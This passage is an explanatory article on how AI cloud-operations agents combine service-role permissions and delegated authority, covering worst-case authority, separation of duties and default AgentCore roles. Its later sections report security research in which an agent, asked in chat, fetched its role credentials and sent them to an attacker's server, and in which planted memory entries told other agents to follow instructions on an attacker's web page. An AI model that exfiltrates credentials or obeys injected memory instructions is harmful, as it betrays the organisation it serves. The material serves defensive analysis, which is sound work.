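# AI agents in cloud management: how service permissions and delegated authority combine

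## Cloud roles, credentials and tool-calling agents

Cloud computing means renting servers, databases and networks from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Customers run these systems by sending requests over the internet, such as to start a server, read a log or change a firewall rule. Since about 2025, the providers have offered AI agents that send such requests themselves. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Companies use these agents to find out why a service is slow, explain a bill, check a new release and, increasingly, make repairs.

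A cloud checks access for every request, and the result depends on the identity used to make it. An agent often has its own identity, with permissions that the person asking lacks. It may also be able to trigger other programs that have further permissions. A permission is an action that the access-control system lets a person or program perform directly, while authority covers everything they can bring about, either directly or by directing other components that act for them. For example, a developer who cannot open a database but can edit a program that reads it has considerable authority over the database's contents despite having no permission on it.

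### Principals, policies and service roles

A principal is anything the cloud can identify and grant permissions to, such as a person, a program or an agent. When a request arrives, the access-control system first establishes which principal sent it (authentication) and then decides whether that principal may perform the requested action (authorization). In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that authenticating a principal does not establish what it is authorized to do. An agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular action.

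Authorization depends on policies, which are short documents that allow or deny listed actions on listed resources, sometimes under further conditions. For example, AWS's guide to limiting its own operations agent includes a policy that allows two actions, both of which read the configuration of functions (small hosted programs), and only for functions whose names begin with "production-". An administrator attaches such a policy to a principal. Other policies may apply to the same request, such as a ceiling that the company sets for all its accounts. The principal's effective permissions are those that remain after the system combines all these policies.

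A service role is a cloud identity made for software. Amazon calls it an IAM role, after Identity and Access Management, its access-control system; Google calls it a service account and Microsoft a managed identity. (People can take on Amazon's roles too, but their use by software is what matters here.)

Giving a program its own role works better than having it log in with an employee's password. A password would work for a while, but the program has to run at night and keep running after the employee leaves. Anyone who copies the password from the program's files can use it until somebody notices and changes it. The password would also give the program all of the employee's permissions, when a backup job needs only to read one database and write to one storage folder. A role can grant that job those two permissions and no others. The drawback is that the software's permissions no longer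 have any fixed relation to those of the people who use it. An administrator can make the role narrower than any user's access, or much wider.

On Amazon's cloud, a role's permission policies list what the role may do, and its trust policy lists which principals may assume it. Trust policies let one program work across several accounts, the containers in which customers keep their resources. *AWS DevOps Agent*, a technical guide on Amazon's community site AWS re:Post, describes this setup for an agent that has to look into many accounts. A role in each account names the agent's central role as one that may assume it. The agent's total access is then the combined permissions of all the roles it can assume, which no single account's policies show.

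### Temporary credentials and the metadata service

A role has no password, so a program needs some other proof that it may act as the role. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the program sends an AssumeRole request to a token service. The service checks the trust policy and, if the caller qualifies, returns temporary credentials: a key identifier, a secret key and a session token, with an expiry time. In AWS's code sample for agent builders, the credentials last an hour. The program signs its later requests with the secret key, and AWS treats each correctly signed request as coming from the role. Anyone who steals the credentials can use them until they expire, so expiry limits the damage.

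The AssumeRole request must come from a principal that the cloud recognises, so the caller needs an initial set of credentials. Code on a rented server gets these from the metadata service, a small web service at an address that only software on that server can normally reach. An administrator first attaches a role to the server. When a program there needs to call the cloud, its software library requests temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service and replaces them before they expire, so nobody has to write a secret into the code. Hosted functions and containers get their credentials through similar local channels.

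This is convenient and better than keeping passwords in files. But the metadata service's credentials identify only the machine, not the program that requested them or the user that program was working for. Providers have added a handshake that blocks some misdirected requests, but ordinary code on the server can complete it. An agent that can run commands on the server can generally obtain the credentials for the server's role, unless someone has blocked access to the metadata service's address.

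### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text, so it acts on a cloud account through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model, called the runtime, first gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model then writes a call, for example to a function that fetches response times, with a service name and a time span as arguments. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes either another call or an answer. Surapani and colleagues include both read and write calls among those that need authorization, which is sensible because logs can contain secrets.

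The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools that servers offer. A developer who wraps a database in an MCP server makes it available to any agent that follows the standard. Developers adopted MCP quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

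A shared format for calls does not determine whose credentials the server uses to access the cloud, and the server always needs some. AWS describes two common cases. When a coding assistant runs on a developer's laptop, the developer specifies the credentials in a settings file, and often chooses an administrator's login or a role meant for production systems. When the agent runs on a hosting service, it has an execution role, which is the service role that an agent or one of its tools runs under. On AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for agents, that role applies to everything the agent does. A developer can write code that requests narrower credentials for a single tool, but cannot use the runtime's settings to narrow them for each call.

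A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code, list every request it could send and grant only the permissions they need. An agent, however, chooses its calls while it runs, based on its input. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent can use any permission it has, regardless of why they granted it. The agent's tools do not limit its calls either, since an agent with access to a command line can bypass its MCP servers and call the cloud directly. AWS, which runs MCP servers for its customers, recommends routing agents through such servers where possible.

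### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer is allowed to read the performance figures of an online shop's checkout service, but not the logs of the customer database behind it. She asks the company's operations agent why checkout is slow.

The agent's web application first checks who she is and whether she may use the agent at all. In Amazon's product, this requires an ordinary permission to send a chat message. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* states that such permissions are separate from those the agent uses to investigate resources. Once she passes this check, the runtime sends her question and the list of tools to the model, which writes a call for the last hour of checkout response times.

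Now the runtime has to turn that call into a request to the cloud, and it must sign the request with somebody's credentials. If it signs with the agent's execution role, as many agents do, **this is the point at which the user's identity drops out**. The runtime still has her name in its own records, but the request that leaves it carries the role's identity. (The runtime could instead pass her identity along, so that her permissions limit the request; how to choose between the two is a question of its own.)

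The cloud verifies the signature, finds that the request comes from the role, combines the policies that apply to the role, and returns the figures. The engineer could have looked these up herself. The figures suggest slow database queries, so the model writes a second call requesting the database logs. The cloud would have refused this request from the engineer, but the role may read the logs, so the cloud returns them. The agent's answer quotes two of the queries, including customer names.

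There was no attack, and both checks worked correctly. The web application confirmed that she may talk to the agent, and the cloud confirmed that the role may read the logs. Neither checked whether she may see what is in the logs, which is presumably what her employer cares about. Surapani and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fact that the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. In an older application, the programmer decided in advance which requests each click could trigger, and could build in the missing check. With an agent, the model decides which requests to make each time a user asks for something.

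The cloud's own log shows only that the role read the database logs. To trace this to the engineer's question, an investigator also needs the runtime's records and a way to match them to the cloud's log.

### The agents on offer in late 2026

Amazon's DevOps Agent shows how much work these agents can now do. AWS (2026) made it generally available on 31 March to investigate incidents on Amazon's own cloud, on other clouds and on customers' own premises. By December its documentation also used the name AWS Ops Agent. In June, AWS (2026) added a preview feature that reviews code changes before release. In the same month Godwin (2026), in *AWS launches FinOps agent for AI cost governance*, reported on a separate Amazon agent that looks for anomalies in cloud spending. According to AWS's *Document history*, the DevOps Agent can now pass cost questions to a specialist agent that is still in preview,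 and can carry out a repair plan one stage at a time.

AWS DevOps Agent uses service roles as its identities. AWS describes one role for the account in which the customer sets up the agent and further roles for each account the customer connects. AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* explains that each Agent Space, the product's name for a workspace, has dedicated roles and its own list of users. The roles and the user list are separate settings, and the administrator has to make them consistent. Chat complicates this a little because it uses the permissions of the operator, a person who works with the agent. Since November, the documentation has included a section on how chat uses these permissions.

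Repairs use yet another role. The agent mostly read data until 25 August 2026, when, according to AWS's *What's new*, it gained the ability to create or modify resources on request. The feature is off until a customer enables it and registers a separate role for changes. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent's run pauses until an operator approves or rejects the call. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days after its release. The ready-made policy for the new role allowed nearly everything except changes to identities and credentials, but the agent receives only a small part of these permissions for each approved step. In one trial the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change. In another it could not reopen a firewall rule because that action was not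 on AWS's list of supported changes. AWS's activity log attributes each approval and action to the operator who approved it, which fills part of the gap in the record.

Google's counterpart is Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant in the Google Cloud console that answers questions about a customer's project and investigates faults in it. At least in the version Google previewed in 2025, an investigation appears to have used the signed-in user's permissions. The engineer's second request would have failed under that design.

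Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that Azure creates a managed identity alongside every agent, and that the customer chooses between a Reader level, for diagnosis, and a Privileged level that can also make changes. Microsoft writes that the agent uses this identity to act "on your behalf". This wording is confusing because the requests carry the agent's identity, and the agent's permissions determine which ones succeed. The agent can use this identity to search logs, performance figures and records of past changes in one investigation, and *Diagnose with Azure observability in Azure SRE Agent* adds that the agent decides which of these to query.

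Microsoft says the agent first tries its managed identity and asks to use a user's permissions only if that identity lacks a permission it needs. Only a user with the agent's administrator role can approve the request. In this product, a user's permissions can therefore extend what the agent can do, but nothing in this sequence uses them to restrict it. The same order applies in chat, in scheduled runs and when the agent works autonomously.

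In a worked example from Microsoft, an engineer with ordinary access to the agent asks it to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan, a manager with the administrator role approves it, and the agent makes the change with its managed identity. Azure checks that identity when the agent makes the change, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the engineer or the manager could have changed the setting directly.

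## How an agent's combined access can exceed every user's

An engineer who asks Microsoft's agent for a repair can, with a manager's approval, get a setting changed that the engineer doesn't have permission to change. Computer scientists described this gap between what people are permitted to do and what they can get done long before AI agents existed, and they developed ways to limit it.

### Permission and authority

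The terms for the two sides of this gap, permission and authority, come from Mark Miller, who studied capability systems. In these systems, a program can use an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. *Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs called Alice and Bob.

Suppose a program called Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not. But Bob is allowed to send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text he requests into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. That authority depends on Alice's permission to write, Bob's permission to talk to Alice, and Alice's behaviour. An administrator can look up both permissions in the access-control system, but would have to read Alice's code to learn what it does with Bob's messages.

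The distinction matters for the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Miller finds it unclear whether this means the least permission or the least authority, and sees an "enormous difference" between the two.

How much authority a job requires also depends on how the request reaches the program. *Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro, compares two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, cp, receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With the second, cat, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them on already open, so cat could do the job with access to nothing else. In practice, both run with all of the user's access. An operations agent works like cp.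 It receives the name of a service in a question, so it needs standing access to every service anyone might ask about.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) restate the distinction for agents: "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." For example, permission to send mail does not determine which mail the agent sends.

### Calculating worst-case authority

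What Bob will manage to do depends on how every program between him and the file behaves, which is usually too hard to predict. A simpler, worst-case calculation assumes that each component will do anything within its permissions for anyone who can influence it.

Let P(x) be the effective permissions of a principal x. Say that x can steer a component y if x can affect what y does, for instance by sending it a message or by writing a file that it reads. The worst-case authority of x is then

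A(x) = P(x), plus A(y) for every component y that x can steer.

Because y may steer further components, computing A(x) requires applying the rule repeatedly. The computation starts with each principal's own permissions. Each round adds to every principal's set the permissions accumulated so far by the components it can steer, and the computation stops when a round adds nothing. It always stops, even if two components can steer each other, because rounds only add permissions and a system has a finite number of them. On a diagram with an arrow from each principal to every component it can steer, A(x) consists of x's own permissions and those of every component reachable from x by following the arrows.

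Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines almost the same quantity for groups of agents and calls it effective autonomy. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages, the arrows run both ways, because a reply can carry instructions just as a request can. Parisel then keeps only the arrows whose potential impact reaches a threshold the organisation chooses, whereas A(x) keeps them all. Finding what every agent can reach through the arrows takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of agents, so a computer can do it for quite large systems.

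### Ana, Ben and a shared agent

Ana, who works in finance, may read billing (b) and approve spending (a). Ben, who looks after the company's services, may restart them (r) and request spending (q). The company gives them a shared operations agent. Because the agent has to help both of them, its execution role holds all four permissions.

The agent can also call a code runner, a hosted tool that executes short programs. Those programs often need to log in to databases, so the runner has its own service role, which can read secrets (s) such as database passwords.

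| Principal | Own permissions | Can steer | Worst-case authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner | s | – | s |
| Agent | b, a, r, q | Code runner | b, a, r, q, s |
| Ana | b, a | Agent | b, a, r, q, s |
| Ben | r, q | Agent | b, a, r, q, s |

In the first round, the agent gains s from the code runner, Ana gains r and q from the agent, and Ben gains b and a. In the second round, Ana and Ben both gain s because the agent now has it. A third round adds nothing. Ana has two permissions of her own but can reach five in total.

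Ana's permission to chat with the agent and the agent's permission to call the code runner appear here as arrows instead of letters. Without the chat permission, Ana would have only two of the lettered permissions. On a list, though, these two arrows would look like the least dangerous entries, because neither one by itself lets anyone read or change anything.

The table leaves out one arrow that Parisel's rule would add, from the runner to the agent. The runner's output goes back to the agent, and a program could print text that changes what the agent does next. Adding the arrow raises the runner's worst-case authority from one permission to five. Anyone who can alter a program that the runner executes then reaches all five, even without access to the chat.

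### Three kinds of authority that no user has

No person at the company holds all five permissions. An agent can give its users more access than any of them has for three reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The simplest way this happens is that the agent's role pools the permissions of several users. Each of b, a, r and q is held by somebody at the company, but nobody holds all four. Pooling can occur whenever one agent serves several teams through one role, and it is not always a mistake. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, gives the example of a payment gateway. A customer who pays online causes money to move between banks, as intended, although she has no permission to operate the banks' systems. The paper therefore separates the authority to cause an action from the authority to perform it directly. Ana's employer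 may be willing to let her have a service restarted when the billing page hangs, but somebody has to decide that, and neither Ana's policy nor the agent's policy shows whether anyone did.

Only software holds s, the permission to read secrets, so a comparison that starts from users' permissions would miss it. The agent's own role does not include s either. If the company limited that role's requests to actions allowed for both the role and the current user, Ana would lose r and q but could still reach s through the code runner, which signs its requests with its own role.

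Finally, some effects require two permissions that the company deliberately gives to different people. Separation of duties is the rule that a sensitive act must involve at least two people. Accountants used it long before computers, and the computing literature on it goes back to a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson. Ben can request spending and Ana can approve it, but neither can do both, so neither can spend the company's money alone. The agent can do both, so either of them may be able to spend the money through a single conversation with it.

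The set A(Ana) contains q and a but no information about spending, so a reviewer has to add a list of effects and the permissions each one requires. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses diagrams that can express "both of these" as well as "either of these", which a diagram of simple arrows cannot.

Removing only one of the agent's two permissions does not restore the separation. If the company removes a, the agent can no longer approve anything, so Ben cannot use it to approve his own requests. But Ana can still ask the agent to request the spending and then approve the request under her own login. If the company removes q instead, Ben can make the request himself and have the agent approve it. The company has to remove both permissions or check which user is asking.

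A payment system that rejects approvals from whoever made the request would not catch this. Both cases involve two identities, a person's and the agent's, and the system cannot detect that the same person was behind both.

Splitting the agent in two does not help either if Ana can talk to both halves. Wu and colleagues group components into trust domains, treating those under common control as one domain however many machines are involved. They also count recovery and update procedures as ways to bring about an action. They work for the security company Havenlon and apply the method to its own product. In their model, the normal procedure requires five trust domains to cooperate, but a route that replaces a certificate requires only three.

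*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures separation directly. For each outcome, it looks for the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome but couldn't if any member were removed. The paper illustrates this with three versions of a bank. In the first, a case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can compensate a client. In the second, the case handler can pay directly, so the coalition has one member. In the third, the case handler requests the payment and a reviewer approves it, so the coalition has two. At Ana and Ben's company, the smallest coalition that could spend money used to be Ana and Ben together. If the payment system accepts a request and an approval from the same role, the agent can now spend money alone.

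Chen and colleagues applied this to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, and worked out who could bring about each one under 13 configurations. When Codex has to ask for approval, 597 of the outcomes are possible. The agent can achieve 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279, so the average number of participants needed per possible outcome is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. In Full Access mode, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone, including the 279 that previously required the user.

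These are coding tools, and a cloud agent's figures could be quite different. The method also counts a required reviewer as a full participant, however careless the review. Still, the Codex result shows why a list of what an agent can do is not enough. The two lists are nearly identical, but under one setting almost half the items need a second participant's consent.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. In Codex, the agent can start other agents, which inherit its permissions. Each new agent can do alone whatever the first could do alone, so more agents hold the same authority, and no outcome requires more participants than before. Parisel raises the related case of a single agent that can both approve access to a resource and use that access, and treats it as a separation-of-duties concern.

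### Why a review of each policy misses this

An auditor who reviewed the four policies in the example one at a time could reasonably approve them all. Ana's policy contains two ordinary finance permissions and the right to send chat messages. Ben's is just as ordinary. The agent's role is broader, but staff already hold every permission in it. The code runner's role has only one permission, and there is a good reason for it.

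To discover that Ana can reach the secrets, the auditor would have to know how the four principals are connected. That information is spread over several places. The chat product lists its users, the agent's settings list its tools, and the code runner's configuration specifies its role. Different teams may manage each.

A user's authority can also grow while her policy stays the same. If the agent's developers add the code runner in March, Ana and Ben both gain s in March. Someone checking for changes to user permissions in April would find none.

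Parisel also describes a case in which an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A reviewer who searches for principals that can read the data will miss that agent.

Removing a permission does not necessarily remove the authority that came with it. OpenCode has a Plan configuration, which Chen and colleagues describe as intended mainly for planning, and which restricts the agent's ordinary file-editing tool. They found that an agent in this configuration could bring about the same 537 outcomes as one in the normal Build configuration. It could still change files from a command line, and it could delegate work to other agents that also had one. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. Someone who saw a planning mode in both products' settings could easily expect the two modes to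 work alike.

### The 1976 result on undecidability

A well-known theorem by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman seems to rule out this kind of calculation. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), they asked whether a single algorithm could determine, for every access-control system, whether a right might spread to someone who lacks it.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an access-control system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. The system has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it. The starting table is safe for a given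 right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that did not contain it just before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses a table of rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol at that point on the tape and, if the machine is reading there, the machine's state. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and they create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine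 whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system.

Miller complains that people often misread the theorem as saying that safety is never decidable. It rules out one algorithm for all systems, and leaves open whether a particular system, or a whole class of systems, can be checked. Harrison and colleagues wrote as much themselves: people who verify operating systems "must consider restricted cases (or individual cases)". They gave two such cases:

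- If every command performs only one basic operation, safety is decidable. The authors thought this class too limited to be of practical interest. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard the problem is for this class, and offered a correction.
- If no command can create subjects or objects, safety is also decidable, but the calculation probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

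Security is much easier to decide in another system from the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented a system for which an algorithm can decide security in time proportional to the system's size.

A(x) is easy to calculate because the calculation restricts the problem even further. It follows the permissions and arrows as they are today, with no commands that could change either. For Ana and Ben, the calculation took three rounds.

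The difficulty returns if an agent can change permissions or create new principals, because its next action may make a calculation from today's diagram out of date. A reviewer can allow for this by overestimating, and treat a principal that can edit a role's policy as already holding every permission it could write into that policy. This keeps the calculation simple but can make A(x) very large, so it helps not to give agents such permissions at all. Amazon's ready-made policy for the repair role does roughly this by leaving out changes to identities and credentials.

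Harrison and colleagues also anticipated how agents lend out their access. In their example of an "indirect" read, a subject may read a file because another subject has the right to. The command gives the first subject the read right and immediately takes it away, so the table looks the same afterwards. They still count this as a leak, because in a real system the first subject would receive the data before losing the right. Similarly, Ana's entry in the company's policies is the same before and after the agent tells her something she could not have looked up.

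### Components that refuse

A developer of these systems might object that A(x) makes them seem riskier than they are. Alice does not have to write whatever Bob sends, and a well-built agent would refuse to approve Ben's spending. If it always refuses, Ben does not really have the authority to approve it.

Miller largely agrees. The thesis distinguishes several quantities. At one end is the authority that Bob will eventually have, given how all the programs behave, which is the thing everybody wants to know and which is intractable to calculate. At the other end is a bound that uses only the arrangement of permissions and ignores behaviour, as A(x) does. Between them is a bound that takes account of the behaviour of some components, those whose code the analyst knows and relies on. Each of these sets contains the one before it:

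eventual authority ⊆ bound from known behaviour ⊆ bound from permissions alone.

If a permission is missing from the largest set, it must also be missing from the smallest. A(x) can therefore reliably rule out a permission, but otherwise shows only that the permission is possible. Miller objects that A(x) leaves too many cases uncertain, and that anyone who treats possible permissions as actual ones will reject acceptable arrangements.

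Miller and Shapiro argue that researchers mistakenly claimed to have proved that capability systems could not do some basic tasks, such as withdrawing access after granting it, because their analyses treated every program as hostile. Programmers were already doing these tasks with small programs that controlled access to an object. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and the bounds on them, using a small model programming language.

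Even Harrison and colleagues advise deleting trustworthy, or "reliable", subjects from the table before testing whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer will nearly always be yes, because a file's owner could always give others access to it.

The objection holds for components that do refuse, and the company can lower its estimate to account for them. Suppose the agent's runtime, which is ordinary code, checks every spending call against the requesting user's permissions. It makes a spending request only for a user who holds q and approves one only for a user who holds a. Ana's worst-case authority then falls to b, a, r and s, and Ben's to b, r, q and s. Neither can spend money alone any more, but both can still reach the secrets because the runtime checks only spending calls.

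The reduction is justified only if the runtime's check covers every route. If the agent can also use its role's credentials from a command line, it can send the approval from there, and Ben can get around the check. For the same reason, OpenCode's planning mode could restrict the editing tool and leave the agent's authority unchanged.

It also matters which component refuses a request. An instruction to the model never to approve Ben's spending does not justify removing anything from A(Ben), because other text the model reads can cause it to disregard that instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating such attacks as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The model may well refuse nearly every time, which is useful because it makes an improper approval less likely, but A(x) includes everything that is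 possible, however unlikely.

A(x) can also be too small. It can reliably rule something out only if the diagram contains every arrow, and a company may not know of them all. For example, the agent may read a shared folder that contractors can write to, or an old script may still pass messages to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method. If they missed a route, the system can do more than they report and may need fewer participants to do it. Limits on single permissions can also add up to more than anyone intended. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two.

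## Service roles created by default

Ana and Ben's company chose its agent's permissions. Many developers do not write a role for their agent. An agent cannot run without one, so the software that installs it often creates a default role, which can grant far more permissions than one agent needs.

Security researchers published three studies of such roles in 2026, two on Amazon's platform and one on Google's. All three come from companies that sell protection for AI agents and so have an interest in alarming results. Still, Amazon does not deny in its published replies that its default role was broad. The disagreement is about whether a broad default is a flaw in the platform or a setting that customers should have changed.

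### Why deployment tools create broad roles

A new agent needs permissions before it can do anything. On AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service, the agent's role must allow the platform to fetch the agent's container image (a package of its code and the files it needs), write to a log and call a language model. If one of these permissions is missing, the first run fails, and the developer has to find the policy line to correct.

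AgentCore's starter toolkit, a command-line program for deploying agents, creates a new role if the developer doesn't specify an existing one. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to the toolkit, advertises "Instant Setup" with a single command. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, a blog post from a security vendor, calls this convenience "the problem".

The toolkit has to write the role's policy before the agent first runs, but the developer may connect more tools, data or other agents later. A policy that named only the existing resources would not cover these additions. The easy solution is a wildcard, an asterisk in place of a resource's name, which matches every resource of that type, including those created later.

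This accounts for some of the breadth, but not all of it. The toolkit creates the agent's image repository itself, and it knows the agent's name, because it uses that name to compute the name of the role. It could therefore restrict the role to that one repository. AWS's advice for production systems is to do exactly this, and the guide includes a policy that shows how. The guide's standard policy for the role nevertheless covers every repository that the account has in the region. (A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world.)

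Another reason is that a missing permission causes an error within minutes, and somebody complains, while an unnecessary permission causes no error, so developers don't notice it. A toolkit that grants too much therefore appears to work better than one that grants too little.

For agents in general, AWS recommends the opposite approach of starting a role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. It also offers a tool that drafts a narrow policy from the account's log of past requests. The tool needs logged requests to work from, so the agent must first run for a while under a different role. A broad default role is defensible as that first stage, but its permissions will be narrowed only if a developer returns to an agent that already works.

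### Why few people look at the role

The toolkit creates the role when the builder leaves out an option, and the builder may never have read the role's policy. The toolkit stores the policy in the account's access-control settings, away from the agent's code, so a colleague who reviews the code won't see it. The role appears in the account's list of roles, but its name consists of a fixed prefix, the region and ten characters computed from the agent's name, so a human reader can't tell from it which agent the role belongs to. People who chat with the agent have no particular reason to think about its role, and the chat works the same whether the role is broad or narrow.

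An AI agent on Google's platform could run by default as a service agent, which is Google's name for a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project. Despite the name, a service agent is not an AI agent. The customer does not create the service account or choose its default permissions.

Automatic creation can also increase the developer's own authority. The toolkit uses the developer's permissions to create the role, so the developer must be allowed to create roles and write policies for them. AWS's guide supplies a policy that allows both for any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. The policy restricts the roles' names but not the permissions the developer can give them. A reviewer applying the cautious rule that follows from Harrison and colleagues' work should treat this developer as already holding every permission that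 could go into such a role, unless the company limits those permissions elsewhere.

### What the AgentCore default role allowed

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the role that the starter toolkit created and reported its findings to Amazon in November 2025. It published them in April 2026 as "Agent God Mode". Unit 42 assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and worked out what that agent's role would let the attacker do next.

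An AgentCore agent can have a memory, which stores recent conversations and longer-term facts. The default role gave each agent access to every memory in the account. An attacker could read what people had told a different agent, or add false entries that the other agent would later rely on. The attacker first needed the memory's identifier, which combines the agent's name with a hard-to-guess string of characters.

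The role could also download any container image in the account, including images of programs unrelated to agents. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's image, and found the second agent's memory identifier in a file inside it. **The permission to read images therefore gave an attacker the only thing they still needed to use the permission on memories.** Someone reviewing the two permissions separately could easily have missed this, because the first looks like access to program files and the second seems harmless as long as nobody knows the identifiers. However, developers have little reason to keep an identifier out of a configuration file, since it is not a password.

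Unit 42 considers the image access perhaps its most serious finding, because images also contain source code and other internal files.

Two further permissions let an agent use other components. AgentCore's code interpreters work like the code runner in Ana and Ben's company, and each has its own service role. The default role could run code in any interpreter in the account, so an attacker could look for one whose role had more permissions than the agent's. The attacker may gain very little if every interpreter has a narrow role. Unit 42 demonstrated the image download, but describes this route only from the policy.

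The default role could also invoke every other agent in the account. An agent built to answer harmless questions could therefore send requests to one with administrative permissions.

The effect on worst-case authority is drastic. Suppose that every agent in an account has the default role. Each agent can then steer all the others, both by invoking them and by writing to their memories, and can steer all the interpreters too. For every agent x in the account,

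A(x) = the permissions of all the agents, plus those of all the code interpreters,

and whatever further components these can steer. The company may think of its agents as separate, but in the worst case they all have the same authority. If one team connects a powerful interpreter, every agent in the account gains its permissions.

If a team writes a custom role for its agent, that role limits what an attacker who takes over the agent can do. It does not stop a neighbouring agent with the default role from reading that agent's memories or invoking it. Preventing this requires changing the neighbours' roles or separately restricting who may reach the team's resources.

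Amazon's security team did not contest Unit 42's description, replying that the automatically created roles have "a flat permission structure" that does not follow the principle of least privilege, and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing.

Palo Alto Networks sells software that finds agents with too many permissions, and recommends it in the study. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* went through the same chain of permissions in June 2026, but Mitigant is also a vendor and sells simulated attacks. Amazon's reply is better confirmation because the company had no commercial reason to agree.

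### AgentCorruption

Unit 42 had not explained how an attacker would gain control of the first agent. Zenity Labs showed one way in work it called AgentCorruption. The group is part of Zenity, a security company that sells protection for AgentCore agents. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), the group published its findings on 8 October 2026 to coincide with a talk at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page lists three posts on the subject, by Lana Salameh, Dmitry Lozovoy and Tamir Ishay Sharbat.

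AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates its programs from those of other agents. A metadata service inside each machine supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers built a simple agent with a tool for sending web requests, then asked it in an ordinary chat to fetch these credentials and send them to a server they controlled. The agent did so, as did another agent with a command line.

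The researchers tested their own agent, so the result does not show how many companies' agents would comply. A different model might refuse such a request, or a developer might leave out the tools that make it possible. Zenity argues that the choice of tool hardly matters, because "the isolation failure is at the platform level". Any tool that can send traffic out of the machine can reach the metadata service.

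The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer. From there, the separate virtual machines no longer made any difference, and what the researchers could do next depended entirely on the default role:

| Permission of the default role | What it led to |
|---|---|
| List the names of logs | The names of all agents and the identifiers of their memories |
| Download any container image | The agents' source code and anything else stored in their images |
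| Invoke any agent | The use of internal agents that the public was never meant to reach |
| List stored sessions and messages | Private conversations between other agents and their users |
| Add and delete messages | Changes to conversation histories and long-term memories |
| Retrieve stored secrets | Keys and login secrets for connected services |

The first row gives a second way to find the memory identifiers, which also appeared in the names of the logs. Keeping the identifiers out of container images would therefore not have protected the memories.

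The last row shows how damage could spread beyond Amazon's cloud. A stored key might give access to a company's customer database at another provider. An attacker with the agent's credentials would have that access too, but a diagram of the roles in the AWS account would not show it.

The permission to write to memories meant the attack could continue after the stolen credentials expired. The researchers used the credentials to add instructions to other agents' long-term memories, directing those agents to consult a web page the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. To an employee, such an agent looks like the same company assistant as before.

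According to Cornelißen, the researchers reached the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. Spcnet.it's less precise headline describes the attack as compromising all the AgentCore agents in a region, which sounds as if it crossed from one customer to another.

### What Amazon changed, and when

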